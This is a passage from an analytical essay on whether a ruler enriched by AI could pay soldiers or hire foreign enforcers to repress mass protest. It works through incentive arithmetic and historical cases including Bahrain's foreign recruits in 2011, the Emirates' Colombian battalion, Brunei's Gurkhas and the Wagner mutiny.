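An example shows how quickly this problem grows. Suppose a soldier who refuses an order to shoot will lose his job if the ruler survives. Obeying would trouble his conscience as much as losing $50,000. If the ruler falls, the soldier will lose the well-paid job whether or not he obeyed, and if he obeyed, he will also face punishment as bad as losing $100,000. The table shows how much more the job must be worth than his best alternative, over the rest of his career, for him to obey. The last column shows the one-time cash payment that would be enough if he received it immediately after shooting and didn't care about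 keeping the job.

| Chance that the ruler survives | Value the job must have | Immediate cash payment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $67,000 | $60,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 20% | $650,000 | $130,000 |
| 5% | $2.9 million | $145,000 |

The first amount rises so steeply because the soldier both discounts his future pay and worries more about punishment. A pay rise could backfire if soldiers took it as a sign of panic. When the ruler has a 50 per cent chance of survival, a job worth $200,000 is just enough. If he raised its value to $300,000 but the announcement convinced soldiers that his chances were only 30 per cent, the job would have to be worth $400,000.

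Cash holds its value much better, and a very rich ruler could afford it. Paying 50,000 soldiers $145,000 each would cost $7.25 billion. But he would need a working bank or a large supply of banknotes, and commanders honest enough to pass the money on. Soldiers paid before the shooting could take the money and go home.

Each soldier's estimate of the ruler's chances of staying in power also depends on what he expects the other soldiers to do. If he hears that another brigade has refused, he has reason to think the ruler will fall, which makes his own refusal safer. Barany (2011) notes that an army can also stay neutral until it is clear who will win.

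Years of privilege protect a ruler more than a late raise because soldiers have had time to build their lives around the regime. According to figures from a Syrian human rights group cited by the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, about 18,000 demobilised members of Assad's army and security forces had received public-sector jobs by the end of 2021. After Assad fell, the new authorities took measures aimed at these employees. Soldiers who can foresee such losses have more reason to fight for the ruler, but only while they think he can win. Assad had given his forces such benefits for years, and they still gave way in less than two weeks.

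### Bangladesh and Madagascar

Several things should have made Bangladesh's army loyal to Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in 2024. Its soldiers were volunteers, it owned profitable businesses, including hotels and a stake in a bank, and its chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, was related to her by marriage. That July, student protests over the allocation of government jobs grew into an uprising. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died, most of them shot by the security forces. On the night of 4 August, Waker told his generals that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, Reuters reported at the time. Hasina fled to India the next day.

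One possible reason is that much of the army's extra income did not come from Hasina. Bangladesh is one of the largest contributors to UN peacekeeping, and soldiers earn far more on these missions than at home. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, later said he had warned the army that it might lose this work if it joined the repression. The army said it received no such message from him. Either way, officers knew that a massacre could endanger their place in the missions, while a change of prime minister probably would not. Junior officers had also said they were uneasy about shooting at the protesters, so Waker had reason to doubt that soldiers would obey an order to fire.

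In Madagascar, one unit's defection was enough to bring down the president. Protests over power and water cuts began in September 2025, and security forces killed protesters in the first days. On 11 October, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army corps that handles personnel and technical services, urged other troops to stop taking pay for shooting their friends, brothers and sisters, then joined the crowd in the capital. President Andry Rajoelina left the country, and a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, took power on 14 October.

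The same unit had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, but that had not made it permanently loyal. Madagascar is also one of the poorest countries in the world, and its soldiers had much less to lose than guards paid from AI wealth would. Better pay might have kept CAPSAT in its barracks. But the unit explicitly appealed to other troops' ties of family and friendship, and higher wages would not have changed whom those troops were facing.

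### Recruiting people who are willing

The strongest argument that pay can secure obedience is that a ruler needs only a small part of the population to serve him. He doesn't need money to change anyone's mind if he can find enough recruits who are already willing to fire on their own people.

In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2020), Scharpf and Gläßel studied who joined Intelligence Battalion 601, the Argentine army's secret police unit, which organised the surveillance, kidnapping and killing of thousands of people between 1975 and 1983. They collected the career records of all 4,287 officers who graduated from the army's academy between 1947 and 1975 and compared the 152 who joined the battalion with the rest.

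Officers with poor grades were much more likely to join the secret police. An average infantry officer had an estimated 2.5 per cent chance of joining if he had graduated at the top of his class and a 9 per cent chance if he had graduated at the bottom. The Argentine army forced officers to retire if it repeatedly passed them over for promotion, and bottom graduates seldom received the advanced training that led to higher ranks. Secret police work gave weaker officers a chance to prove their value because it was unpleasant enough to keep better-placed officers away.

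The army rewarded battalion members for this work. They served about 16 months longer than officers with similar grades and tended to retire at higher ranks, with better pay and pensions. The officers with the worst grades were more likely to start in the department that carried out kidnappings.

Scharpf and Gläßel conclude that ordinary career worries, more than ideology or cruelty, led officers to join. They have since written a book extending the argument to Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and The Gambia. In *The secret police playbook*, a post on Don Moynihan's newsletter, they contrast their findings with the common assumption that true believers fill such organisations.

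The evidence for this motive is indirect. Officers could ask to join the battalion, but the general staff decided who joined, so commanders may have chosen weak officers whether or not they wanted to join. Scharpf and Gläßel also had no direct measure of officers' beliefs. Grades explain only a small part of who joined, and about nine in ten infantry officers at the bottom of their class never joined.

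These officers were willing largely because their other prospects were poor, so a ruler may not need to pay very much. High pay could even make willing recruits harder to find. Suppose 500,000 people in a country would shoot at protesters for an ordinary salary. If the job pays modestly and has a bad reputation, perhaps one million people apply, including all 500,000, so half the applicants would obey an order to shoot. If the ruler offers ten times as much, five million might apply. Even if the higher pay makes another million people willing to shoot, only 30 per cent of the applicants would obey, and all five million would have reason to claim that they would.

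The ruler would still have a larger number of willing people to choose from if he could identify them. He could start recruits on low pay, watch how they treat prisoners or break up small protests, and save the high wages for those who proved reliable. Argentina's army did something similar when it rewarded officers after they had served. Testing recruits this way takes years, so a ruler who suddenly became rich from AI could not hire a tested force immediately.

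Fear of punishment may do little to discourage such recruits. Scharpf and Gläßel expect the people with the worst prospects to take the risk even if they might go to prison later. Once they have committed crimes, they also have a strong personal reason to keep the ruler in power.

But 152 officers could not have held back a crowd of 100,000. A ruler facing mass protest needs tens of thousands of reliable people, and selecting that many is much harder.

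Iran has come closer than most countries to paying for a loyal security force. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which is separate from the regular army, owns large construction and energy businesses. It also controls the Basij, a volunteer militia that recruits through mosques, schools and universities and gives its members advantages in university admissions and state jobs. These forces helped put down mass protests in 2009, 2019 and 2022. When the currency collapsed in late December 2025, protests spread across the country again, and security forces killed thousands of people in January 2026, most of them within two days. The government acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups reported many more. The forces did not split, and the government survived the protests.

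Privileges probably helped, particularly among commanders who would lose their businesses under a new government. But the same currency collapse had sharply reduced what ordinary members' pay could buy, and enough of them obeyed anyway. Iran had spent decades selecting members for religious and political commitment, and many had taken part in earlier crackdowns and had reason to fear revenge. They had also seen the government survive every previous uprising. A ruler who could offer only money would lack most of these advantages.

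## Do foreign recruits obey where citizens would refuse?

Foreign recruits have mostly obeyed the rulers who hired them, but it is hard to show that they obeyed because they were foreign. In Bahrain in 2011, security forces that included many foreigners put down a mass uprising and did not split. But their commanders were Bahraini, and most of the protesters were Shia, while the officers and recruits were Sunni. An all-Sunni force of Bahrainis might have done the same.

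Soldiers in Algeria and Madagascar hesitated to shoot at people like themselves, but a ruler with money can hire foreigners who lack such ties to the population.

### Why hire foreigners?

Barany (2020), in *Foreign Contract Soldiers in the Gulf*, gives several reasons why monarchs find foreigners useful. They tend to have no relatives or friends among the population, so a ruler can send them against citizens with more confidence. They generally have no political aims in the country and seldom join attempts to overthrow its government. In a rich country they also cost less than citizens, and the ruler can dismiss them or lose them in battle without angering local families.

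Britain was already bringing in troops from Balochistan and India in the nineteenth century to help control the coast of what is now the United Arab Emirates, according to *Demography and Bahrain's Unrest* (al-Shehabi, 2011). Al-Shehabi thinks rulers have less reason to worry about the loyalty of foreign troops, as long as they pay them properly. The risk-analysis company RANE (2012) similarly argued that foreign recruits protected Bahrain's government from the defections that sectarian divisions can cause, and contrasted Bahrain with Syria, which relied on its own citizens.

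A foreign recruit usually depends on the ruler for his right to live in the country as well as for his pay. If he loses his job, he may have to leave at once, along with any family he has brought, whereas a citizen could stay and look for other work.

Recruits from poor countries also have a low outside option, but this does little to prevent a coup. In the simplified example with rents of $500 billion a year, cutting the outside option from $20,000 to $3,000 lowers the loyalty wage only from $726,000 to about $714,000. Foreigners are much cheaper to keep loyal only if they would struggle to hold power after seizing it. If this difficulty reduced the chance of a successful coup from 30 per cent to 3 per cent, the loyalty wage would fall to about $74,000.

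A foreign sergeant who barely speaks the language seems unlikely to seize power himself. Pakistani officers have served in several Arab countries, and *Pakistani troops aid Bahrain's crackdown* (2011) reports that one of them, Brigadier Zia ul-Haq, helped Jordan's army suppress Palestinian fighters in 1970. Zia later seized power in Pakistan, not Jordan. Foreign soldiers can still be dangerous if they support a local prince or general who could rule in his own name.

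A low outside option matters more when the ruler fears refusal. Suppose a foreigner could earn $3,000 a year at home and wanted only $12,000 extra to carry out orders he disliked, because he knew nobody in the crowd. He would obey for $15,000, compared with $70,000 for the enforcer in the earlier example. The assumption that shooting strangers troubles him less needs evidence more than any other part of the argument.

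### Who serves in the Gulf monarchies?

Most foreign soldiers in the Gulf are Sunni Muslims from other Arab countries and South Asia. Barany reports that Gulf armies think most highly of Jordanians, who often become non-commissioned officers. Moroccans, Yemenis and Syrians usually serve in the lower ranks. Many of the Pakistanis come from Balochistan, a province bordering Iran. Kuwait has a brigade of Bangladeshis for supply and maintenance.

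These governments generally reserve officer rank for citizens, so foreign soldiers serve under citizens, often members of the ruling families. Herb credits those families' control of the ministries for the monarchies' survival. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia also admit only citizens to their national guards. If rulers thought foreigners were always more loyal, we might expect to find them in those units.

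No public data show how many foreigners serve. Barany based his account on more than 150 interviews with officers, politicians, academics and security experts between 2011 and 2019. The table gives his estimates.

| Country | Foreign share | Who the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Up to 85% | Armed forces, excluding officers and conscripts |
| United Arab Emirates | At least 70% | Enlisted men, counting only Omanis and Yemenis |
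| Kuwait | 25–50% | Regular armed forces in 2016, including stateless residents |
| Bahrain | 64% | Staff of the National Security Agency in 2009 |
| Bahrain | 18% | Air force, counting only Pakistanis |

Some of Barany's sources put the foreign share of Kuwait's lower ranks closer to 80 per cent. Saudi Arabia has a smaller proportion of foreigners than most of its neighbours, and Oman has the fewest, because Omanis regard military service as prestigious and fairly well paid.

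Estimates disagree even about the size of Bahrain's forces. IHRC, a campaign group, puts the National Guard at about 2,000 people, most of them foreign, while an official inquiry described three brigades of around 400. *Pakistanis in Bahrain*, an online encyclopedia article, cites a Wall Street Journal estimate of up to 7,000 Pakistanis in a police force of 25,000. But the International Institute for Strategic Studies counts only about 11,000 people in the police, national guard and coastguard combined. Naturalised recruits add to the confusion because official statistics count them as Bahraini, though many of their neighbours consider them foreign.

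Information about pay is also scarce. Barany says that Colombians in the Emirates earn several times their salary at home. In 2015 The New York Times reported that they received $2,000 to $3,000 a month, compared with about $400 in Colombia. That is $24,000 to $36,000 a year, less than the $40,000 we assumed for good pay in the Gulf. A ruler can therefore greatly increase a foreigner's income for less than a citizen's ordinary wage.

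Citizenship can be worth more to a foreign recruit than the salary. Barany describes it as a rare reward after ten to fifteen years of distinguished service, but Bahrain has granted it more freely because its rulers want more Sunni citizens. According to al-Shehabi, estimates of how many people Bahrain has naturalised for political reasons range from 50,000 to 200,000, which would be between a tenth and a third of all citizens.

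### A recruiting network that outlasts governments

Bahrain has kept foreign soldiers for about a century, despite having less oil income than Qatar or Abu Dhabi. Lutfi's *The Baloch Network behind Bahrain's Regime Stability* explains this through the Baloch, an ethnic group whose homeland spans Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan. By some estimates, they make up around 40 per cent of the lower ranks of Bahrain's army.

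Bahrain began recruiting Baloch soldiers partly by accident. In 1923 its rulers wanted a standing force and asked Britain to help bring in a unit from Oman. They learned only when the unit arrived that most of the men were Baloch. Within months they dismissed most of the unit for failing medical and background checks. They then asked the remaining soldiers to find replacements, and Bahrain's rulers have kept asking Baloch soldiers for recruits ever since.

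Lutfi interviewed several of the main recruiters. Many were low-ranking soldiers who worked as drivers, gardeners, cooks or watchmen in the homes of senior officers. They had little formal authority, but they could talk to both the officers and their own relatives abroad. A recruiter whose job depends on the ruler's trust has good reason to choose carefully which relatives he recruits, so recruiting through personal connections may provide some of the screening that high pay makes harder.

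The network also protects Bahrain from foreign governments that might cut off its supply of soldiers. In the 1970s, while Pakistan was fighting Baloch separatists, it became reluctant to let Baloch men train in foreign armies. Bahrain's Baloch soldiers found recruits in other countries instead.

A newly rich ruler could not buy such a network quickly. Money could attract applicants from anywhere, but he would have to rely on contractors or foreign governments to tell him which ones to trust.

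### Bahrain in 2011

The uprising in Bahrain is the best test of whether foreign enforcers will act against a large crowd. Protests began on 14 February and centred on a roundabout in the capital, Manama. Security forces cleared it three days later, but the government soon withdrew them and the protesters returned.

The fullest account of what followed is the *Report of the Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry* (Bassiouni, Rodley and colleagues, 2011). The king appointed the commission, but its five members came from abroad, and they documented killings and torture by his forces.

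On the morning of 13 March, protesters barricaded the main highway near Manama's financial district. Police armed only with batons came to clear it, but they were outnumbered and fled when some of the protesters charged. Reinforcements with tear gas, rubber bullets and a water cannon fought the crowd for hours but could not reopen the road. The retreat looks more like fear than refusal, but it shows that hiring people without local ties does not help much if they are too few or badly equipped.

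That night the king decided to ask for troops from the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), an alliance of six Arab monarchies. The first Saudi units crossed the causeway into Bahrain the next evening, when more than 10,000 people were at the roundabout. On 15 March the king declared a state of emergency, and on 16 March his forces cleared the roundabout again.

The interior ministry's police led both clearing operations. The Bahraini army assisted in the first and oversaw the second. During the second, a National Guard brigade protected the police from behind. Barany reports that the government used mainly Pakistanis against the protesters, though he gives no numbers. Louer (2013) concludes in *Sectarianism and Coup-Proofing Strategies in Bahrain* that the security forces defended the regime "without any qualms".

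Louer attributes this partly to the exclusion of Shia Muslims from the security forces, in a country where Shia movements dominated the opposition. Foreign recruits were therefore selected for being Sunni, like the royal family, as well as for being foreign. The campaign group ADHRB (2017) cites a research review by Dorothy Ohl, an analyst at the US Department of Defense, who found that scholars attributed the cohesion of Bahrain's forces to their shared Sunni identity.

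To separate the effects of nationality and religion, we would want to know what Shia soldiers, foreign or Bahraini, would have done, but the government did not employ them in the units that mattered. Syria offers a partial comparison, because the soldiers in Assad's Alawi units were citizens and also fired on crowds mostly from another sect. Religious division can apparently produce obedient soldiers without foreign recruitment, though Bahrain has so few Sunni citizens that its rulers might not have found enough recruits among them.

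### What did Saudi Arabia and the Emirates contribute?

Soldiers from allied states probably committed little of the violence in Bahrain. Bassiouni and colleagues put the whole GCC deployment at about 5,000, including support staff and naval units, well above the 1,500 Saudis and Emiratis in early reports. According to Bahrain's government, these forces guarded oil fields and other important sites, stood ready to resist an Iranian intervention, and took no part in clearing the roundabout.

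The commission found no evidence that GCC troops had violated human rights. It investigated a claim that a Saudi unit shot a woman on 16 March and concluded that the unit was Bahraini. But much of its information about the troops' role came from the government. An analysis from the Middle East Institute says the GCC force "encouraged but not directly backed" the crackdown.

The allies still helped by moving into bases that Bahraini units had left to deploy on the streets. But they may have helped more by making the king's survival look much more likely. In the earlier example of a soldier deciding whether to shoot, raising the ruler's chance of survival from 50 to 90 per cent cut by two-thirds how much the soldier had to value his job to be willing to shoot. An ally who could change soldiers' expectations by that much would help a ruler more than a very large pay rise would.

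We don't know whether Bahrain's forces needed this reassurance, since they had already cleared the roundabout once in February without it. The paid recruits and their native commanders were evidently willing to use force, and the allies may have given the king the confidence to order it again.

Bahrain also looked for more paid recruits. International Business Times cites a report that foundations run by Pakistan's armed forces were recruiting 1,000 men for the National Guard. The Bahrain Center for Human Rights relayed claims that as many as 800 had been hired within a few weeks, though it could not confirm them. If the National Guard had only 1,200 members, 1,000 new recruits would have nearly doubled it.

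Some of the Pakistanis hired around this time were less obedient than their employers had hoped. According to Lutfi, a large group of new army recruits organised a protest for better wages, and commanders flew more than 400 of them home. Barany dates the expulsions to March 2013 and counts 180 men. The recruits had tried to bargain with the ruler, as citizen soldiers do, but he could get rid of them within days. The army then asked its long-serving Baloch soldiers to find more reliable replacements.

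### The Emirates and the Colombians

An oil-rich ruler in the United Arab Emirates tried to buy a complete foreign battalion. *Secret Desert Force Set Up by Blackwater’s Founder* (Mazzetti and Hager, 2011) revealed that Erik Prince, the founder of the security company Blackwater, was building the force under a $529 million contract. In November 2010, dozens of Colombians recruited as soldiers for it landed in Abu Dhabi with papers that described them as construction workers.

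The planned force had 800 men, and DW cites estimates of 580 to 800 recruits. If the contract ran for five years, it would have cost about $132,000 a year for each of 800 soldiers. Training, equipment and the company's profit would account for much of that, so the soldiers received far less.

The New York Times obtained documents that listed suppressing internal revolts among the battalion's purposes. The government might have used it against unrest in migrant workers' camps or against pro-democracy protests. After the story appeared, the Emirates confirmed hiring Prince's company, Reflex Responses, for "operational, planning and training support", according to EBSCO's *Reflex Responses*.

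Mazzetti and Hager report that Prince told his staff to hire no Muslims because he did not trust Muslim soldiers to kill other Muslims. Bahrain's rulers did recruit Muslims, but they used Sunnis to control a mostly Shia opposition. The difference makes sense if soldiers care more about whom they are shooting than about their own citizenship. The Emirates' citizens are mostly Sunni, so a Jordanian or Pakistani Sunni might have sympathised with them in a way that a Colombian Catholic would not.

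The Emirates had no mass uprising in 2011, and there is no public record of the battalion ever confronting a crowd there. The rulers' willingness to pay for the battalion is good evidence that they expected foreigners to obey, but not that they were right.

They have also trusted a few foreigners with senior commands. Barany found that foreign officers were very rare in the Gulf, with only five British officers on loan to the Emirates in 2015. But Mike Hindmarsh, a retired Australian general, commanded the Emirati Presidential Guard for years. A foreign general has little chance of making himself ruler, which may be an advantage in someone commanding the troops nearest the palace.

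In 2015 the Emirati government sent several hundred Latin American soldiers, most of them Colombian, to fight in Yemen. Barany lists Chadians, Chileans, Sudanese and Ugandans among the other foreigners who fought for the Emirates there. More recently, Colombian veterans have fought in Sudan for the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the country's army. Some said recruiters had promised them guard work in the Emirates. The Emirati government denies supporting the group.

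These deployments show that good pay can persuade experienced soldiers to risk their lives in a war that has nothing to do with them. But the deployments are weak evidence about how the same men would treat an unarmed crowd, because an armed enemy gives a soldier a reason to shoot that such a crowd does not.

### Brunei's Gurkhas

Brunei, a small oil state on Borneo, has relied on foreign soldiers for more than sixty years. In December 1962, British forces, including Gurkha soldiers recruited in Nepal, put down an armed revolt against the sultan. His son and successor, Hassanal Bolkiah, invited the British Gurkhas to stay after Brunei became fully independent in 1984, according to The Gurkha Museum's *Guardians of the Sultanate*. He still rules, and the British Army's *The Royal Gurkha Rifles* lists one of the regiment's two battalions as based in Brunei.

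The sultan pays for this garrison, but its officers answer to the British government. That makes Britain a patron state, meaning a foreign government that supplies, permits or controls a ruler's foreign enforcers. It could refuse to let its soldiers fire on Bruneian protesters, however much the sultan paid.

The sultan of Brunei also has his own Gurkhas. The Gurkha Reserve Unit, formed in 1974, guards him and his family. It recruits veterans of the British, Indian and Nepalese armies and the Singapore police, as well as some Bruneian citizens, according to The Star's *Brunei Sultan renames Gurkha Reserve Unit* (2024). An online encyclopedia article, *Gurkha Reserve Unit*, lists about 2,000 members, but the International Institute for Strategic Studies has estimated 400 to 500.

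This arrangement has lasted for half a century without a coup by the guards, which counts against the idea that paid foreigners must eventually turn on their employer. The recruits benefit from a reputation built over decades, and a man who misbehaved could damage the prospects of others from his village. But Brunei has fewer than half a million people, its citizens pay no income tax, and it has had no serious uprising since 1962, so the sultan may never have needed to find out whether his guards would shoot.

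### Foreign guards who could not save their ruler

Muammar Gaddafi used foreign fighters during the 2011 Libyan uprising, including men from Chad, Sudan, Mali and Niger. Some arrived during the war, while others had lived in Libya and served in its army for years. Their numbers remain disputed because rebels often mistook Black Libyans and migrant workers for mercenaries. Amnesty International documented beatings and killings of people with no connection to the fighting.

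Some of these recruits fought for Gaddafi for months. But much of the regular army in eastern Libya had defected in the first days, and from March a NATO-led coalition bombed the forces that remained. Rebels took Tripoli in August and killed Gaddafi in October. His foreign fighters could not replace the many Libyan soldiers he had lost, especially once the bombing began.

Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, relied on guards from Cuba. On 3 January 2026, US forces seized him and his wife in a compound where Cuban guards surrounded them, according to OPB's *At least 24 Venezuelan security officers killed in US operation to capture* (2026). Cuba's government said 32 of its military and police officers died in the operation (Associated Press, 2026), though it was unclear exactly what work they had been doing.

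In its statement, quoted by Newsday (2026), the Cuban government said that the men died "after fierce resistance" or in the bombing. A government has reason to describe its dead this way, but so many deaths make it unlikely that the Cubans stood aside. At least 24 Venezuelan security officers also died, so there is no clear sign that the foreigners were more loyal than the locals.

Maduro got these guards through a deal with Cuba's government, which supplied bodyguards and intelligence analysts in exchange for heavily discounted fuel that covered about a third of the island's needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cubans Are ‘Scared and Nervous’ After US Attack Destroys Morale* (2026). A ruler with AI wealth might make a similar deal, offering a poorer government money or computing power in return for experienced security officers. The officers' families and careers would remain in their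 home country, so they would have strong reasons to obey its orders. If Havana had made a deal with Washington, it could have told the Cubans to leave.

Foreign guards may have protected Maduro from Venezuelan officers for years, but they could not stop the United States from capturing him. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, then took office in his place. Libya and Venezuela provide little evidence about whether foreigners refuse orders to shoot civilians, because both rulers fell to a much stronger military power.

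### The resentment of citizens

Foreign enforcers can cause some of the unrest that a ruler hires them to control. On 9 March 2011, thousands of people marched on Bahrain's immigration office to protest against the naturalisation of foreign Sunni soldiers. Al-Shehabi notes that Sunni citizens complained too, because naturalised foreigners competed with them for jobs in the security forces and moved into their neighbourhoods.

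When order broke down a few days later, mobs attacked foreigners. Bahrain's interior ministry counted four expatriates dead and 88 injured. One of the dead and 58 of the injured were Pakistani. Bassiouni and colleagues concluded that attackers singled out Pakistanis because some Pakistanis served in the army and police. Many victims were labourers with no connection to either. About 2,000 Pakistanis fled their homes, according to Pakistan's foreign ministry.

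This violence may have made the foreign recruits more loyal. A Pakistani policeman who saw crowds attack other Pakistanis had good reason to think he would lose more than his job if the king fell. His employer could offer him protection, while the opposition's supporters were telling naturalised foreigners to get out. The protesters might have weakened the forces more by promising recruits that they could stay.

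Foreign enforcers also find it harder to gather information. Barany says that Pakistanis in Bahrain's forces seldom speak more than basic Arabic, which makes it difficult for them to deal with the public. They can hold a roadblock, but they will struggle to follow a conversation in a café or work out who organised a march. Bahrain has apparently recruited Arabic and Persian speakers for some intelligence work, so a ruler can reduce this problem by choosing recruits who speak the local languages. But those recruits may also find it easier to sympathise with the public.

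Foreign recruits can also form local ties over time. Lutfi reports that many Baloch settled in mixed neighbourhoods of Manama, took an Arabic surname and sometimes married into Sunni Arab families. Other recruits live apart in barracks and military towns. A ruler who offers citizenship gives his soldiers a strong reason to serve well, but their children grow up as locals, with classmates and neighbours they might not want to shoot. He would have to keep recruiting from abroad to maintain a force with few local ties.

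The governments whose soldiers are recruited may also object. By 2013, Colombia's defence ministry was alarmed at how many of its best soldiers were leaving for the Emirates, according to TRANSCEND's *Colombia Worries as Troops Join Arab Mercenary Force* (2013). The more a ruler pays, the more he damages the armies he recruits from, and the more reason their governments have to stop him.

### Could a large country copy Bahrain?

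Bahrain had about 1.2 million residents in 2011, fewer than half of them citizens. IHRC puts Bahrain's army at over 13,000 people. Adding the institute's estimate of 11,000 for the internal forces gives about 24,000 security staff, or one for every 50 residents. With the higher estimates of 25,000 police and 2,000 national guards, the total would be 40,000, or one for every 30. These ratios are rough because the figures come from different years.

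The table applies them to a country of 50 million people.

| Group | Number in Bahrain | Same ratio in a country of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| National Guard | 1,200–2,000 | 50,000–83,000 |
| Pakistanis in all forces | 10,000 | 420,000 |
| Police, National Guard and coastguard | 11,000 | 460,000 |
| All security staff, lower estimate | 24,000 | 1 million |
| All security staff, higher estimate | 40,000 | 1.7 million |

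The number of Pakistanis is Barany's estimate, and it leaves out Jordanians, Syrians and Yemenis. A country would therefore need more than 420,000 foreigners to match Bahrain's proportion. If half its security staff came from abroad, it would need between 500,000 and 830,000. For comparison, Pakistan's entire active armed forces have about 650,000 people.

The model looks even harder to copy when enforcers are counted per citizen rather than per resident. Most of Bahrain's residents are foreigners who can be deported if they cause trouble, and few of them joined the uprising. A country where nearly everyone is a citizen would need at least two million enforcers to match Bahrain's number per citizen.

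Recruiting and housing enough foreign soldiers would be harder than paying them. A million soldiers at $30,000 each, roughly what Colombians earned in the Emirates, would cost $30 billion a year in wages, or 6 per cent of rents of $500 billion. But the ruler would have to find a million people fit for the work, house them among a hostile population, and persuade several foreign governments to let them go. A Gulf emir can fill a battalion with 800 experienced Colombians, but there are far too few of them to police a country the size of Colombia, which has about 53 million people.

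A ruler of 50 million people could more realistically hire foreigners for a guard corps and leave ordinary policing to citizens. A corps as large relative to the population as Bahrain's National Guard would need 50,000 to 83,000 people. They could protect the palace and the broadcasting stations, and perhaps hold the capital for a while, but they could not control protests in twenty cities at once. The ruler would still need citizens to do that, and they could refuse.

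Such a corps would also be much larger than any foreign guard in the Gulf or Brunei, and large enough to choose the country's next ruler. Egypt's mamluks, foreign-born soldiers whom the sultans had bought as slaves, took the throne in 1250.

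## Do hired forces turn on the people who pay them?

A rich ruler can prevent one common cause of mutiny, unpaid wages. But well-paid forces have also turned on their employers, usually because they expected to lose their position or because someone else had more influence over them. Russia had spent billions of dollars on the Wagner Group, but the group rebelled in 2023, a week before a deadline that would have ended its independence. Other hired forces have served for generations without rebelling, so counting only the rebellions would overstate the risk.

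### Machiavelli's case against mercenaries

Niccolò Machiavelli, who organised a citizen militia for Florence before writing *The Prince* in about 1513, argued that mercenaries fight only for a small wage, which is not enough to make them willing to die for their employer. He said they are glad to serve in peacetime but leave when war comes.

Better pay might solve that problem, but it would not answer Machiavelli's argument about commanders. He argued that an incompetent mercenary captain loses his employer's wars, while a competent one wants power of his own and may take it from his employer. Milan hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice, and he beat the Venetians at Caravaggio in 1448. He then allied with them against Milan and became its duke in 1450.

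Machiavelli thought auxiliaries, soldiers on loan from another ruler, were even more dangerous than mercenaries, because they arrive united and already obey someone else, while mercenaries need time to unite behind a leader. Wagner is a useful test of both arguments because it was a mercenary force in Russia and closer to an auxiliary one in Africa.

### Wagner's mutiny

Wagner's owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had grown rich from catering contracts with the Russian state. His fighters served in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, and for years the government denied any connection with them. But on 27 June 2023, three days after the mutiny ended, President Vladimir Putin told soldiers at the Kremlin that the state had paid for the entire group (The Moscow Times, 2023).

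Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget* gives Putin's breakdown of the money. The table also includes the catering income of Prigozhin's company Concord, with all amounts converted at the exchange rate in OCCRP's *Kremlin Confirms Putin's Meeting with Exiled Rebel Prigozhin*.

| State spending, May 2022 to May 2023 | Roubles | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner's pay | 70.4 billion | $780 million |
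| Wagner's bonuses | 15.9 billion | $176 million |
| Insurance | 110.2 billion | $1.22 billion |
| Concord's catering contracts | 80 billion | $886 million |
| Total | 276.4 billion | $3.06 billion |

Putin wanted the mutineers to look ungrateful, so he had reason to make the sums sound large. Concord also had to buy food with the catering money, so Prigozhin could keep only what was left.

Even so, the fighters earned good money. In January 2023 the US government estimated that Wagner had about 50,000 people in Ukraine, four-fifths of them convicts Prigozhin had recruited from prisons. Split among 50,000 people, the pay and bonuses come to about 1.7 million roubles ($19,000) each, roughly twice the average Russian wage. Wagner was smaller for much of that year, so those who served all of it probably earned more. Convicts who survived six months also received pardons.

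A dispute over who commanded these men led to the mutiny. In early 2023 Prigozhin began publicly accusing Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu of withholding ammunition. On 10 June the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin refused, because the contracts would have put his fighters under Shoigu and left him without an army. Putin sided with the ministry on 13 June.

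On the evening of 23 June, Prigozhin claimed that the ministry had attacked a Wagner camp and announced a march against its leaders. The Federal Security Service opened a case against him for armed mutiny, which carries up to 20 years in prison. By the next morning his men had occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, almost without a fight, and a column was driving towards Moscow. Fighters in the column shot down several military aircraft on the way and killed at least ten airmen. That evening Prigozhin ordered the column to turn back when it was, by his own account, about 200 kilometres from the capital.

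President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had negotiated a deal in which the state would drop the charge, Prigozhin would move to Belarus, and fighters who had not joined the march could sign contracts with the ministry. Prigozhin said afterwards that he had marched to prevent Wagner's destruction and had never meant to overthrow the government. That may be true, but he also had few alternatives, because no general or regular unit had openly joined him and a few thousand men could not have held Moscow for long.

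But Putin's other forces were not eager to fight for him. Soldiers in Rostov mostly stood aside, and Prigozhin's column covered hundreds of kilometres before it turned round. Some of Putin's forces might have joined Prigozhin if he had looked more likely to win.

Days later Putin met with Prigozhin and his commanders at the Kremlin. By Putin's account, he offered to let the fighters keep serving together under another Wagner commander, and Prigozhin refused on their behalf. On 23 August, Prigozhin's private plane crashed north of Moscow, killing all ten people on board, including Prigozhin and Dmitry Utkin, who had helped found Wagner. US officials suspected a deliberate explosion, and the Kremlin denied involvement.

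More money would probably not have prevented the mutiny. Prigozhin could make demands of the ministry only while he had an army. Once his fighters signed the contracts, he would have had to trust the state to keep its promises to him. If the state did kill him, he was right not to trust it. The same commitment problem makes soldiers dangerous when they expect an employer to disband them.

The fighters had less to lose from the new contracts than Prigozhin did, but many still followed him. Although the state supplied their pay, they received it from him, often in cash, and he had recruited them and obtained the convicts' pardons. A ruler who pays soldiers through a contractor may be buying loyalty to the contractor. He can avoid this by paying each soldier directly, but if the contractor already has an army, the change may provoke a mutiny, as it did in Russia.

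### Guards for African presidents

Wagner came to the Central African Republic in 2018 at the request of President Faustin-Archange Touadéra, whose army was fighting several rebel groups. It became his government's main security partner and has protected him personally for years. Clery and Beloumou Olomo's *In C.Africa, Russia's Wagner Group muscles in on daily life* reports that Wagner received lucrative gold and diamond contracts in return. Wagner also helped Touadéra win a 2023 referendum that allowed him to stay in power indefinitely, according to HotNews.ro's *În interiorul ultimului bastion Wagner din Africa*.

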